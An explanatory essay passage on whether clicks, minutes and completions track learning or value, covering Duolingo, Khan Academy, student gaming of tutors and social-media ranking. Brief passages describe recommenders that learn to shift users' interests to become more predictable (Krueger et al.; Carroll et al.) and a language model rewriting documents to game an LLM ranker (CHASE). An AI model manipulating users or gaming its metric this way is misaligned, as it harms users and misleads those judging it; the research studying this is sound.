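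After about four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi on independent tests. These figures include winners who rarely or never went to the centres, so they do not have the drop-out problem of the Battleship subset. The weakest pupils gained about as much as the strongest in absolute terms, but far more relative to what they would otherwise have learned, because similar pupils without a place made almost no progress at school.

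The trial tested the whole programme, including the extra hours and the group teaching, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from setting work at the right level. Pupils also took the tests at the end of the programme, not after a gap. On the schools' own exams, which covered grade-level material, the winners improved in Hindi but not significantly in mathematics. A pupil who moves from second-grade to fourth-grade arithmetic has learned a lot but could easily score no higher on a seventh-grade exam.

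Mindspark and the enormous submarine both made the task easier, but from different starting points. A seventh-grader who has not mastered subtraction can learn little from an algebra exercise, so going back to subtraction increases what each minute teaches. In the difficulty model, this moves the exercises from near-hopeless towards the middle of the scale, whereas the enormous submarine moved the task towards the trivial end, where a child can score without estimating. Mindspark also sets the difficulty according to the pupil's answers, not how long pupils stay, and raises it again as the pupil improves, which softening gives no reason to do.

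Easier content does not suit every pupil. *Learning Gains from Online Math Practice at Varying Difficulty Levels*, a 2026 conference paper, used data from over 37,000 American pupils who practised on the learning platform IXL. Pupils at every level of prior achievement benefited from content at or above their school grade. The study was observational, so pupils who attempted harder content may have differed in other ways. Grade-level exercises may also be manageable for a pupil a few months behind but too hard for one two and a half years behind, as many of the Delhi pupils were.

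## Completion, sessions and minutes as measures of learning

Different versions of an app can look better depending on whether practice is counted in sessions, minutes or finished lessons, as with attempts and minutes in the number-line game. The language app Duolingo has publicly explained why it switched from one count to another.

### How Duolingo counts practice

Duolingo teaches through short exercises. Users earn experience points, compete on leaderboards and try to keep a streak of consecutive days. The company studies what its users learn, but those studies do not help with its daily A/B tests. Its blog describes the proxy metrics for learning it has used instead.

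The first measure was total sessions, the number of activities people completed. Harder lessons take longer, so someone with 15 minutes a day could finish five easy sessions or three hard ones. Repeating short, easy sessions therefore raised the count more than moving on to new material.

Duolingo then switched to total time spent learning. This total depended heavily on a small group of very active users, and changes to competitive features such as leaderboards raised it mostly by getting them to practise more. Suppose nine learners practise for 5 minutes a day and a tenth practises for 120. If a new leaderboard pushes the tenth to 150 minutes, total time rises by 18% although the other nine practise no more than before. Duolingo therefore decided to aim for a higher share of learners who practise for at least 15 minutes a day, a share that stays at 10% in this example.

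The current metric, Time Spent Learning Well, favours the "path", a sequence of lessons, stories and reviews that introduces new material. The rough formula is:

time spent learning well = minutes on the path + 0.5 × minutes in other activities

The other activities include timed games and extra practice. Suppose Ana, near the start of a course, completes six 3-minute path lessons, while Ben completes four 6-minute sessions of extra practice.

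| Metric | Ana | Ben | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sessions | 6 | 4 | Ana |
| Total minutes | 18 | 24 | Ben |
| Time spent learning well | 18 | 12 | Ana |

Any of these rankings could differ from a ranking by learning. If Ana took Spanish at school and already knows the early lessons, while Ben is recalling half-forgotten words, Ben probably gains more. The formula doesn't include what the learner knew before, got right or still remembers a month later. Minutes can also include time spent on something else, because the clock on school platforms can keep running while a student leaves a task open (Zomer, 2024, *Some online platforms are starting to measure 'student engagement' at school*).

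Many learners pursue points, which become their own proxy for learning. Some Duolingo users used to collect points in bulk in the last days of a month to finish a monthly challenge, so Duolingo based the challenge on varied tasks instead. It also raised the points for path lessons to match rewards more closely to effort and learning. In an experiment, a partial version of this change added about 1.1 million minutes of use a day, and the full version added about 1.8 million. These figures are again totals, and the increase may have come mainly from the most competitive users, since the change affects leaderboards. Duolingo does not report how the extra minutes were distributed among users or whether people learned more.

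Duolingo also tried shorter lessons, hoping that people would do more of them, but the "time spent learning well" metric fell. If people had finished more lessons in less time, the change could have looked like a success under the old session count. Making the path longer always raised the metric, which Duolingo attributes to learners' enjoyment of progress and new content. Asking less of learners therefore does not always raise this measure of engagement.

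### What people learn on Duolingo

Duolingo justifies favouring the path by citing an "independent study", funded by a Duolingo grant, in which completed lessons were the strongest predictor of learning. *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo* (Sudina and Plonsky, 2023) followed 287 American learners of Spanish or French for six months. At the start and end, participants took a written test and a speaking test in which they repeated sentences aloud. Both scores improved by about a third of a standard deviation. The table shows how closely the gains correlated with different kinds of use.

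| Measure of use | Written gains | Spoken gains |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons completed | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total minutes | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Level reviews | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Stories completed | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Lessons predicted gains better than minutes did, and minutes barely improved predictions of written gains once the model included lessons. This supports Duolingo's emphasis on lessons but not its decision to measure them in minutes. The formula's weights also look doubtful, because stories on the path count in full but were almost unrelated to gains, while level reviews, which count for half, were among the best predictors of spoken gains. Duolingo has since redesigned the app, so today's categories may not match those in the study.

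All of these relationships are weak, and the models explained at most 6% of the variation in gains. Learners chose how much to practise, but they had to log in at least twice a week to participate, which excluded light users and may have weakened the correlations.

González-Fernández and de la Viña (2025), in *The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation*, compared 221 Spanish speakers who learned English on Duolingo with 116 who attended classes. Duolingo funded this study as well, but the researchers planned and ran it independently. After 16 weeks, adjusting for earlier scores, app users did better in grammar and in recognising words, classroom learners did better in listening, and the groups did equally well at producing words. Self-reported weekly study time did not predict gains. Participants chose between the app and classes themselves,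 so the differences may partly reflect who prefers an app. About 60% of the app users named listening as the skill they had developed most, although it was the one in which classroom learners did better.

### Gaming the system

A learner can also finish exercises without doing the thinking they require, which researchers call "gaming the system". Learners mainly do this by guessing rapidly until the software accepts an answer or by clicking through hints until the last one gives the solution. In either case, the software records a completed exercise.

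Points can encourage users to fixate on an app's rewards. In *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Guo and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 30,000 posts and comments from Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 users who had done so. The reasons they identified included competitiveness and copying other users. Because they recruited only people who had become fixated, the interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

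Software can detect gaming from the timing and order of a student's actions. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) applied a set of rules to student records from ASSISTments, an online system for maths problems. They divided each record into 20-second clips and searched the clips for 13 patterns. An answer within five seconds counts as a guess, and a student who spends three seconds or less on each hint is probably looking for the solution at the end of the hints. In one pattern, the student enters a wrong answer and then quickly enters it again in a different place.

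Among 402 seventh-graders who could get hints and feedback at any time, the rules flagged about 5% of clips as gaming the system. Nearly all the students (94%) gamed at least once, but only 9% did so in a tenth or more of their clips. Students gamed more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a number, so switching to multiple choice may raise completions partly because guessing is easier.

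Students who gamed more learned less. The researchers estimated each student's tendency to game on a scale where the average is 0 and only about 5% of students score above 1. A student at 1 scored about half a standard deviation lower on the final algebra test than a student at 0 with similar earlier scores. Gaming may not have caused the whole difference. Students with weaker state test results gamed more, some perhaps because they were already struggling with the material.

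For *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues asked ten university students to talk through chemistry problems as they solved them. The students often said more while gaming than at other times, and noticed more errors, but planned less. In this small group, therefore, gaming was not simply a lack of effort. The paper also cites an earlier study in which features of the software explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, over five times as much as students' own characteristics.

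Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* describes a seventh-grader whose program told her to "isolate the variable". She did not understand the question, and the program gave her no way to look up the word "isolate", so she clicked each possible answer in turn. In another class, few students watched the videos that explained difficult concepts, because the program counted a video as a hint and deducted points.

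Gaming can also distort how software chooses the next exercise. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added simulated gaming to records from two maths programs. Models that estimate what a student knows tended to become less accurate, especially when the simulated students guessed at random. A student who guesses correctly may then get exercises that are too hard, which gives them more reason to guess.

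Attempts to reduce gaming have had mixed results. According to the review by Vanacore and colleagues, one early system showed students an animated dog that looked frustrated when they gamed and pleased when they made an effort. It also intervened on the material they had skipped. Students gamed less and did better on a post-test than a control group. Displays that showed students their own behaviour reduced gaming in two other studies, but neither measured learning. Delaying hints by ten seconds reduced their use without changing overall performance.

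Vanacore and colleagues analysed a randomised experiment in which 1,976 seventh-graders used one of four algebra programs for nine half-hour sessions. One version of ASSISTments gave immediate hints and feedback, and another withheld both until the end of each problem set. For a student with an average tendency to game the system, the delay lowered the final score by about 0.10 standard deviations. For a student at 1 on the gaming scale, it made no difference. Only the few students above that level may have benefited, so withholding help from everyone would probably do more harm than good.

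The other two programs were games. DragonBox, in which students free a dragon from a box by solving a disguised equation, raised scores by about 0.08 standard deviations compared with immediate help, and there was little sign that the effect depended on how much students gamed the system. From Here to There!, in which students rearrange expressions on the screen, had almost no effect on the average student and probably a slightly negative effect on students who gamed the system a lot. Turning a lesson into a game is therefore not a reliable remedy. The estimates for students who gamed the system a lot are uncertain, because the researchers could observe this behavior in only one of the programs and had to infer who would have done it in the others.

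### Who counts as finishing a course

A completion rate depends on who is counted in the denominator, so it means little if the denominator isn't stated. Suppose 1,000 people enrol in a free online course, 600 open the first lesson, 250 finish the first week and 100 finish the course. The completion rate is 10% of those who enrolled, 17% of those who opened the first lesson and 40% of those who finished the first week.

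Research on learning apps has the same problem. In Sudina and Plonsky's study, 787 people took the first tests, 427 of them met the study's requirements, and 288 took the final tests. That is 67% of those who qualified, or 37% of those who began. *Evaluating the reading and listening outcomes of beginning-level Duolingo courses*, by Jiang, Rollinson and colleagues, tested 225 people who had already completed a beginner course. Its results show what people who finish can do, which may be much more than a typical person who downloads the app will achieve.

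People also enrol for different reasons. Someone who joins a statistics course for the unit on regression, learns it and leaves has succeeded, but lowers the completion rate. In Sudina and Plonsky's sample, 233 of the 287 learners gave fun or leisure as a reason for studying and only 11 gave school. Learners with such aims may have no particular reason to finish. A platform could ask people when they enrol whether they plan to finish, and count only those who say yes. That would be fairer to the course, but it would leave out people who came to browse and might have stayed if the teaching had been better.

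Commitment does not guarantee completion either. In the comparison with Duolingo, the classroom learners had paid non-refundable fees at a school that awards official certificates, yet 72 of 188 dropped out. So did 135 of 356 app users, and the rate was 38% in both groups. These equal rates do not fit González-Fernández and de la Viña's suggestion that higher drop-out among app users may have left only the most motivated of them in the study. The study offered app users 100 euros for completing it, so ordinary users probably leave more often.

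A provider can raise its completion rate by shortening the course. If 80% of the remaining students continue through each week, about 107 of every 1,000 who start will finish a ten-week course, and 328 will finish a five-week one. The shorter course triples the completion rate, but the same number of people get through the first five weeks in either case. Nobody learns more, and the 107 who would have finished the longer course get five fewer weeks of teaching. Easier quizzes or a lower pass mark can also raise the rate.

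This calculation assumes that people leave at the same rate whatever the length of the course. Some might stay if the end were closer, so more people could learn more from a shorter course. The calculation is also only arithmetic, and there is no direct evidence that providers of large online courses dilute them to raise completion, or that students learn less as a result. Getting such evidence would take a randomised experiment that compares the full and reduced courses on a delayed test. Duolingo's trial of shorter lessons is a partial parallel, but it measured time rather than learning.

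### Whether more use causes more learning

Duolingo defends features that keep people coming back by saying "they can't learn if they churn" (stop using the app). This is hard to dispute, since a day spent only keeping up a streak may teach very little but may also keep someone from quitting. It is harder to establish how much people learn from an extra hour on the app.

Companies often report results for students who used a program as recommended. Education Next describes a study by Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs a maths practice site. Students who used the site for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week gained 0.26 standard deviations, but only 4.7% of students did so. If the other students gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be about 0.01 standard deviations.

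Even the gain among heavy users may not come from the program, since motivated students would probably improve with any material. A study of DreamBox, another maths program, found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences, so motivation is a less likely explanation. But teachers who organise regular practice may also teach better in other ways.

Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) describes a larger analysis of Khan Academy that includes light users. The analysis covered about 200,000 American students, who used the site for an average of about six hours a year. Scores on an outside test rose roughly in line with use, with no sign of a minimum amount needed to benefit. Use ranged up to about 30 hours a year, so the study can't show what would happen if the site replaced ordinary lessons.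 The researchers followed students over several years to allow for differences between them, but they did not assign use at random. Some of them work for Khan Academy, and another, Emma Brunskill, serves on its research advisory board.

Brunskill advises teachers to focus on the skills students master on the site instead of the time they spend there. When the researchers measured use by skills mastered, the benefits appeared more equal between stronger and weaker students. Mastery is probably a better target than minutes, since students can't master a skill by leaving the site open. But students who learn quickly will master more skills in any case, so the number of skills mastered can predict test scores even if the site contributes little.

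Experiments can avoid these selection problems by changing how much people practise. The Math Garden experiment on success rates increased practice by making exercises easier, and its results suggest that extra practice can cause extra learning. A prize can also increase practice, but some psychologists worry that people will lose interest in the activity once the reward ends.

*Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in India with Freadom, an app that helps children learn to read English. The study randomly assigned 138 schools, with about 9,300 pupils in grades 1 to 6, either to a reading contest or to normal use of the app. The contest ranked children by the number of stories they completed, and the top 1,000 won a set of six books.

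During the contest, children in the contest schools completed an average of 3.1 stories, compared with 2.1 in the other schools. In the 12 weeks after it ended, they completed 75% more stories than the control group. The averages include children who never opened the app, so drop-out does not distort the comparison. The prize did not seem to reduce children's interest in reading, but the contest schools had also received extra notifications and messages to parents, which may have made the app more familiar.

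The later difference is small in absolute terms, at 0.70 stories per child compared with 0.40. A story usually takes no more than ten minutes, so this is at most about three extra minutes of reading per child over 12 weeks. About 20% of the contest group and 19% of the control group were still using the app at the end. Most of the extra reading came from active users who read more, not from children who would otherwise have stopped using the app.

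A contest that counts finished stories could have led children to choose the easiest ones. Agrawal and colleagues checked this by comparing each story's level with the child's grade. The contest increased use, and the share of stories above a child's grade did not fall and may have risen slightly. Personalised recommendations did not produce this result, because new users all saw the same ranked list of stories. The researchers did not test the children's reading.

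## What clicks and watch time miss in recommender systems

Duolingo and Freadom choose from libraries designed for teaching. Social networks and video sites rely mainly on engagement signals to choose from a huge, constantly changing supply of posts, few of which were made to teach.

### How a feed puts posts in order

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes an outline of its feed. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts first:

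score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the published code, X combines about sixty such predictions. A reply has ten times the weight of a like, and copying a post's link has forty times. Suppose the feed has to order two posts about a new vaccine, and only likes and replies count.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
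|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 20% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Provocative claim | 5% | 3% | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For the same user and predictions, the provocative claim ranks first when a reply weighs 10 and second when it weighs 5. The order changes at a weight of 7.5. In 2023, Twitter gave a reply the weight of 27 retweets and a like the weight of half a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply therefore counted as much as 54 likes, which would give the provocative claim more than twice the explanation's score. The formula also heavily penalized posts that the user would probably mark as unwanted, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

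In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) analysed how a platform should weight different user behaviours. The best weights for users favour behaviours that the system can predict accurately and that reliably indicate that someone values a post. For producers, it also matters that a behaviour is hard to manipulate. Using data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, they calculated that the best weights for users would also have reduced misinformation, but they did not test this by trialling a new feed.

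### Impulses and considered preferences

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. A feed that ranks by engagement treats revealed preferences as what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

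In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and views items one after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. The thoughtful side gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

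items per visit: T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit: S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user's thoughtful side wants. The second covers the items the user views afterwards on impulse, which take time but bring no value. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1 for illustration.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
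| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

A platform that records only the length of visits would see almost the same improvement in the second and fourth rows, but users gain in one and lose nearly everything in the other. If p rises above about 0.91, a visit has negative value for the user, who stops coming. The platform would see visits grow to 20 items and then stop, much as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

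Content that is harder to stop watching can also be better. If v rises with p, so that it is 2 + p instead of 2, the user gets the most value from a visit when p is about 0.68. That visit lasts 12 items and has a net value of 14.7. Visits are longest, at about 29 items, when p is about 0.95, but by then the net value has fallen to zero. Pursuing engagement therefore helps the user at first and later harms them, as in the model of an app's difficulty.

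The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and fails only because it treats time spent as evidence of happiness. A platform that pursued only revenue could knowingly do the same damage. The model assumes that the user's thoughtful side is right about what is good for the user, and it isn't based on measurements of real users. Its "value" is also not the same as learning, since a thoughtful person may just want to watch comedy for an evening.

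### The audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) examined whether Twitter's feed showed people things they would rather not see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

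The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
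| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The audit supports the claim that the ranking picked political tweets that users wanted less than the ones they would have seen otherwise. It does not support the broader claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want, because users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and these tweets also made them feel a little happier.

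The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, giving a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. It also removed hostility towards the user's own side while leaving hostility towards opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this one-sidedness.

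Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or come back to it. The pool of tweets was very small, and the algorithm had chosen half of it. The pool may have had too few respectful tweets from political opponents for users to pick.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When they put together a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources than an engagement-based feed did and found the result more satisfying. The sample was small and excluded people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

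### Changing what users want

A recommender's average accuracy can rise because it predicts its users better or because it ends up with users who are easier to predict. Suppose a system predicts the clicks of 50 users with 90% accuracy and those of another 50 with 60%, for an average of 75%. If half of the less predictable users get annoyed and leave, the average rises to 80%, even though the system predicts each remaining user's clicks no better than before.

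*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning algorithm will improve its results by changing its users. On a simulated news site, recommendations changed users' interests and affected which users stayed. The researchers then trained several recommenders side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Users' interests changed earlier, faster and further than under ordinary training, although the measure of success was the same. The copying favoured recommenders whose users had become easier to predict. Rotating the recommenders among separate groups of users removed the effect in simpler tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

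Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose interests drift towards what they expect to be shown. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item, and another maximised engagement over the long run. The researchers scored users' choices against both their interests at the time and their initial interests.

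| Recommender | Score by current interests | Score by original interests |
|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting interests | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards interests that made their choices more predictable. Users ended up with items that had no value by their original standards. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting users' interests would increase engagement, and they note that nobody has measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice. People's interests also change for good reasons, for example when a course makes them curious about statistics, and a penalty on change could discourage that too.

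A field experiment on Spotify temporarily changed what people listened to. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen showed them ten podcasts to try. Half of the randomly assigned groups of users got podcasts that an algorithm had matched to their taste in music, and the other half got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

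Personal recommendations raised the number of people who played a podcast by 36% and the average number of plays by 29%. Among those who listened, the variety of categories each person played fell by about 11%. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 for someone who listens to a single category, 0.69 for an even split between two and 1.39 for an even split between four. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another. The personal recommendations attracted additional listeners, so comparing only people who chose to listen could be misleading, but the researchers estimated a similar fall in variety for people who would have listened in either group.

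The effects also reached parts of the app where the recommendations didn't appear, but were smaller there. The differences quickly shrank or disappeared after the experiment ended, so two weeks of narrower recommendations did not seem to change people's tastes permanently. Less variety is not necessarily worse. Someone learning Italian may do better with six Italian podcasts than with one podcast from each of six categories. The experiment recorded what people played, but not whether they enjoyed it or learned from it.

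Spotify did not update its recommendations during those two weeks, but most feeds keep learning from what users do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good, and the recommender learned from users' behaviour during it. Engagement remained higher after the campaign, and the evidence suggests that the feed itself had changed. A temporary campaign can therefore have lasting effects through the algorithm even if users' interests have hardly changed.

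### How producers respond

Producers also adapt to a ranking. Many online creators believe that algorithms favour provocative posts and adjust what they make, according to research reviewed in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026). These beliefs may be wrong, but they still affect what creators post. The evidence of copying is more direct. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites a 2019 analysis of Facebook's most popular American pages for religious and ethnic groups. People outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of these pages, mostly by reposting content that had already attracted high engagement.

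Engagement also rewards quality, so creators can gain by making better content. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, tricks such as clickbait, or both. It predicts that higher-quality posts will also use more tricks, and finds this pattern in Twitter data. In the model, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. Making tricks harder does not always help, because it can lower the average quality of what people consume.

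*CHASE* (2026) simulated the process over 20 rounds. One language model repeatedly rewrote documents to raise their rank, a second ranked them, and a third judged their quality. The features that raised a document's rank became less closely tied to quality, even though the ranker never changed. John and colleagues call this closed failure. The simulation had no human writers or readers, and the results varied considerably across its six subject areas.

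### Quality scores and surveys

YouTube once ranked recommended videos by clicks, which rewarded a misleading title as much as a good video. In March 2012, it began to favour time watched (YouTube, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, 2012). In Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on Why Views Are a Bad Metric*, a YouTube executive says that views fell by almost 20% in a day, that watch time later rose sharply, and that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. This is the company's own account, and the rise in watch time is weak evidence that recommendations improved, because the change was designed to raise it. Watch time still seems to have been the better proxy, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the change also made users more likely to keep coming back over the long term. But people may keep watching a video that isn't worth their time,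 and watch time doesn't capture this.

Platforms have added signals that don't depend on engagement, such as quality scores, which rate an item without regard to who is viewing it. When YouTube began to rank tabloid-style and other "trashy" videos lower, people at first watched slightly less. Their watch time had fallen by 0.5% at the three-week mark, but by three months it exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and in both cases a test that short would probably have favoured the lower-quality feed.

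Platforms also ask users directly whether, for example, a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered, and the ranking uses those predictions. In a 15-day test at Facebook, using such predictions to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

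Predictions of people's survey answers can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, posts with a predicted answer two standard deviations above average will have actual answers averaging only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Answers also depend on whether people are asked if they like a post or if it is good for the world. On five-point scales, people mostly choose 4 or 5, and YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with options that go up to "absolutely outstanding".

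Companies could instead let users control the ranking, but on most platforms no more than a few percent of users do. Surveys record only what people think of an item, which can differ from what they learn from it, as it did in the Harvard lecture experiment.

### Evidence that engagement tracks value

The main evidence for engagement ranking is that people return more often when they have it. Several platforms keep a group of users on feeds that mostly show the newest posts first. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend much less time on the platform and return less often, even after months or years. In experiments in 2020, such feeds cut time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Returning is a more deliberate choice than scrolling to the next post, so it is probably better evidence of value.

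Retention can still show that a feed is better than nothing without showing that it is better than a less engaging one. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people return as long as a visit has positive net value, so the version with 19 items and a net value of 1 would keep its users.

In the 2020 experiments, newest-first feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Abandoning an algorithm can therefore make a feed worse. But the experiments don't show that ranking by engagement alone leads to better sources, because the usual rankings also included quality scores.

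Engagement may be closer to value for films and series, since choosing a film for the evening usually takes more thought than watching whatever plays next. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) combines a model of viewing on Netflix with an experiment that randomly altered recommendations. It attributes most of the extra viewing that recommendations cause to matching people with suitable titles rather than simply showing them titles. The gain was largest for moderately popular titles, which people might not find otherwise. The study measured success by viewing, and all the researchers had worked for Netflix or received payment from it.

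### Field experiments with other rankings

Recent experiments suggest that the effects of changing a feed depend on the direction of the change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises one, published in 2026, in which researchers randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic feed or a newest-first one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change, so turning an algorithm off may not reverse its effects.

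In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X together. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one of these rankings or to the usual feeds for six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension reordered posts and, in some versions, added or replaced them. For example, one version favoured posts with compassion and reasoning, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

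On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds. These users could therefore spend more time on X than they did with its usual feed, and a platform may not always have to choose between engagement and other goals. Users still reported slightly worse experiences, most clearly those who got the added news, so more time on X did not mean greater satisfaction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on phones, so a change to the whole platform could have larger effects.

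Stray and colleagues also tested what people knew about the news, whereas the Twitter audit and the Spotify experiment did not test knowledge of any subject. None of the five rankings had a significant effect on news knowledge, even the one that raised news to as much as 15% of the feed. People may have scrolled past the added posts or already known the stories from elsewhere. The questions covered only current events, so the result is little evidence about whether a feed could teach someone statistics. But a platform that counted the news posts on people's screens would have recorded a large improvement, even though the test detected no gain in knowledge.

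## Recommenders of educational content

Educational recommenders can favour the lessons learners like over the ones they need, and few researchers have checked whether this happens. More time with one should still be better evidence of learning than more time on Facebook, because educational recommenders choose from material made for teaching.

### What the systems are tuned for

Askarbekuly and Luković (2024), in *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems*, searched three databases of computing research and found 28 relevant studies among 1,395 papers. The systems in almost half of these studies were designed to get high user ratings, which could be stars or behaviour such as clicks. Twelve systems were designed to improve something closer to learning, which was academic performance in eight of them and an estimated probability that the student had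 learned a concept in the other four. One of those four estimated this probability from how often learners interacted with each other, which is an engagement signal.

Nine of the systems, about a third, assessed learning outcomes in some way. Two of those nine studies used only simulated learners and two had no evaluation, so just five tested real students with formal assessments.

Askarbekuly and Luković offer several explanations. Researchers may have copied their methods from entertainment and shopping, where a click or a sale is close to what the company wants. They may also assume that relevant material engages students and that engaged students learn, or they may find learning too hard to measure. The assumption about engagement is doubtful, because one of the 28 studies found that students' satisfaction and self-evaluation did not necessarily rise with their academic performance.

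The review covers only journal papers, mostly about formal education, so it provides little evidence about commercial platforms. Some newer systems combine both kinds of target. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a vocabulary tutor that considers both long-term learning and the probability that the learner stays engaged.

### Popular courses and easy courses

Collaborative filtering learns from what earlier users chose, and those choices depended partly on what the system showed them. Suppose two statistics courses are equally good, but 60 people have taken one and 40 the other. The site puts the more popular course at the top of the page, and 80% of new learners take whatever is at the top. After 200 more learners, the totals are 220 and 80, so the leading course's share has grown from 60% to 73%. It will keep approaching 80%, although the course is no better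 than the other.

Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2020), in *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation*, tested part of this loop with about 618,000 ratings of 30,399 online courses. They trained two common types of recommender on each learner's older ratings and checked the recommendations against the newest ratings. The more popular a course was, the more likely the recommenders were to suggest it. Demand did not fully explain this, because even among learners who went on to choose a course, the recommenders were more likely to have suggested it if it was popular. Nobody acted on these recommendations, so the study could not show whether the bias changes over time.

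A bias toward popular material matters more when that material doesn't teach better, which may be the case in medical education. *Recommender Systems in Health Professions Education* cites a study of online videos by Camm and colleagues, who found no correlation between a video's quality score and its views, likes or search ranking.

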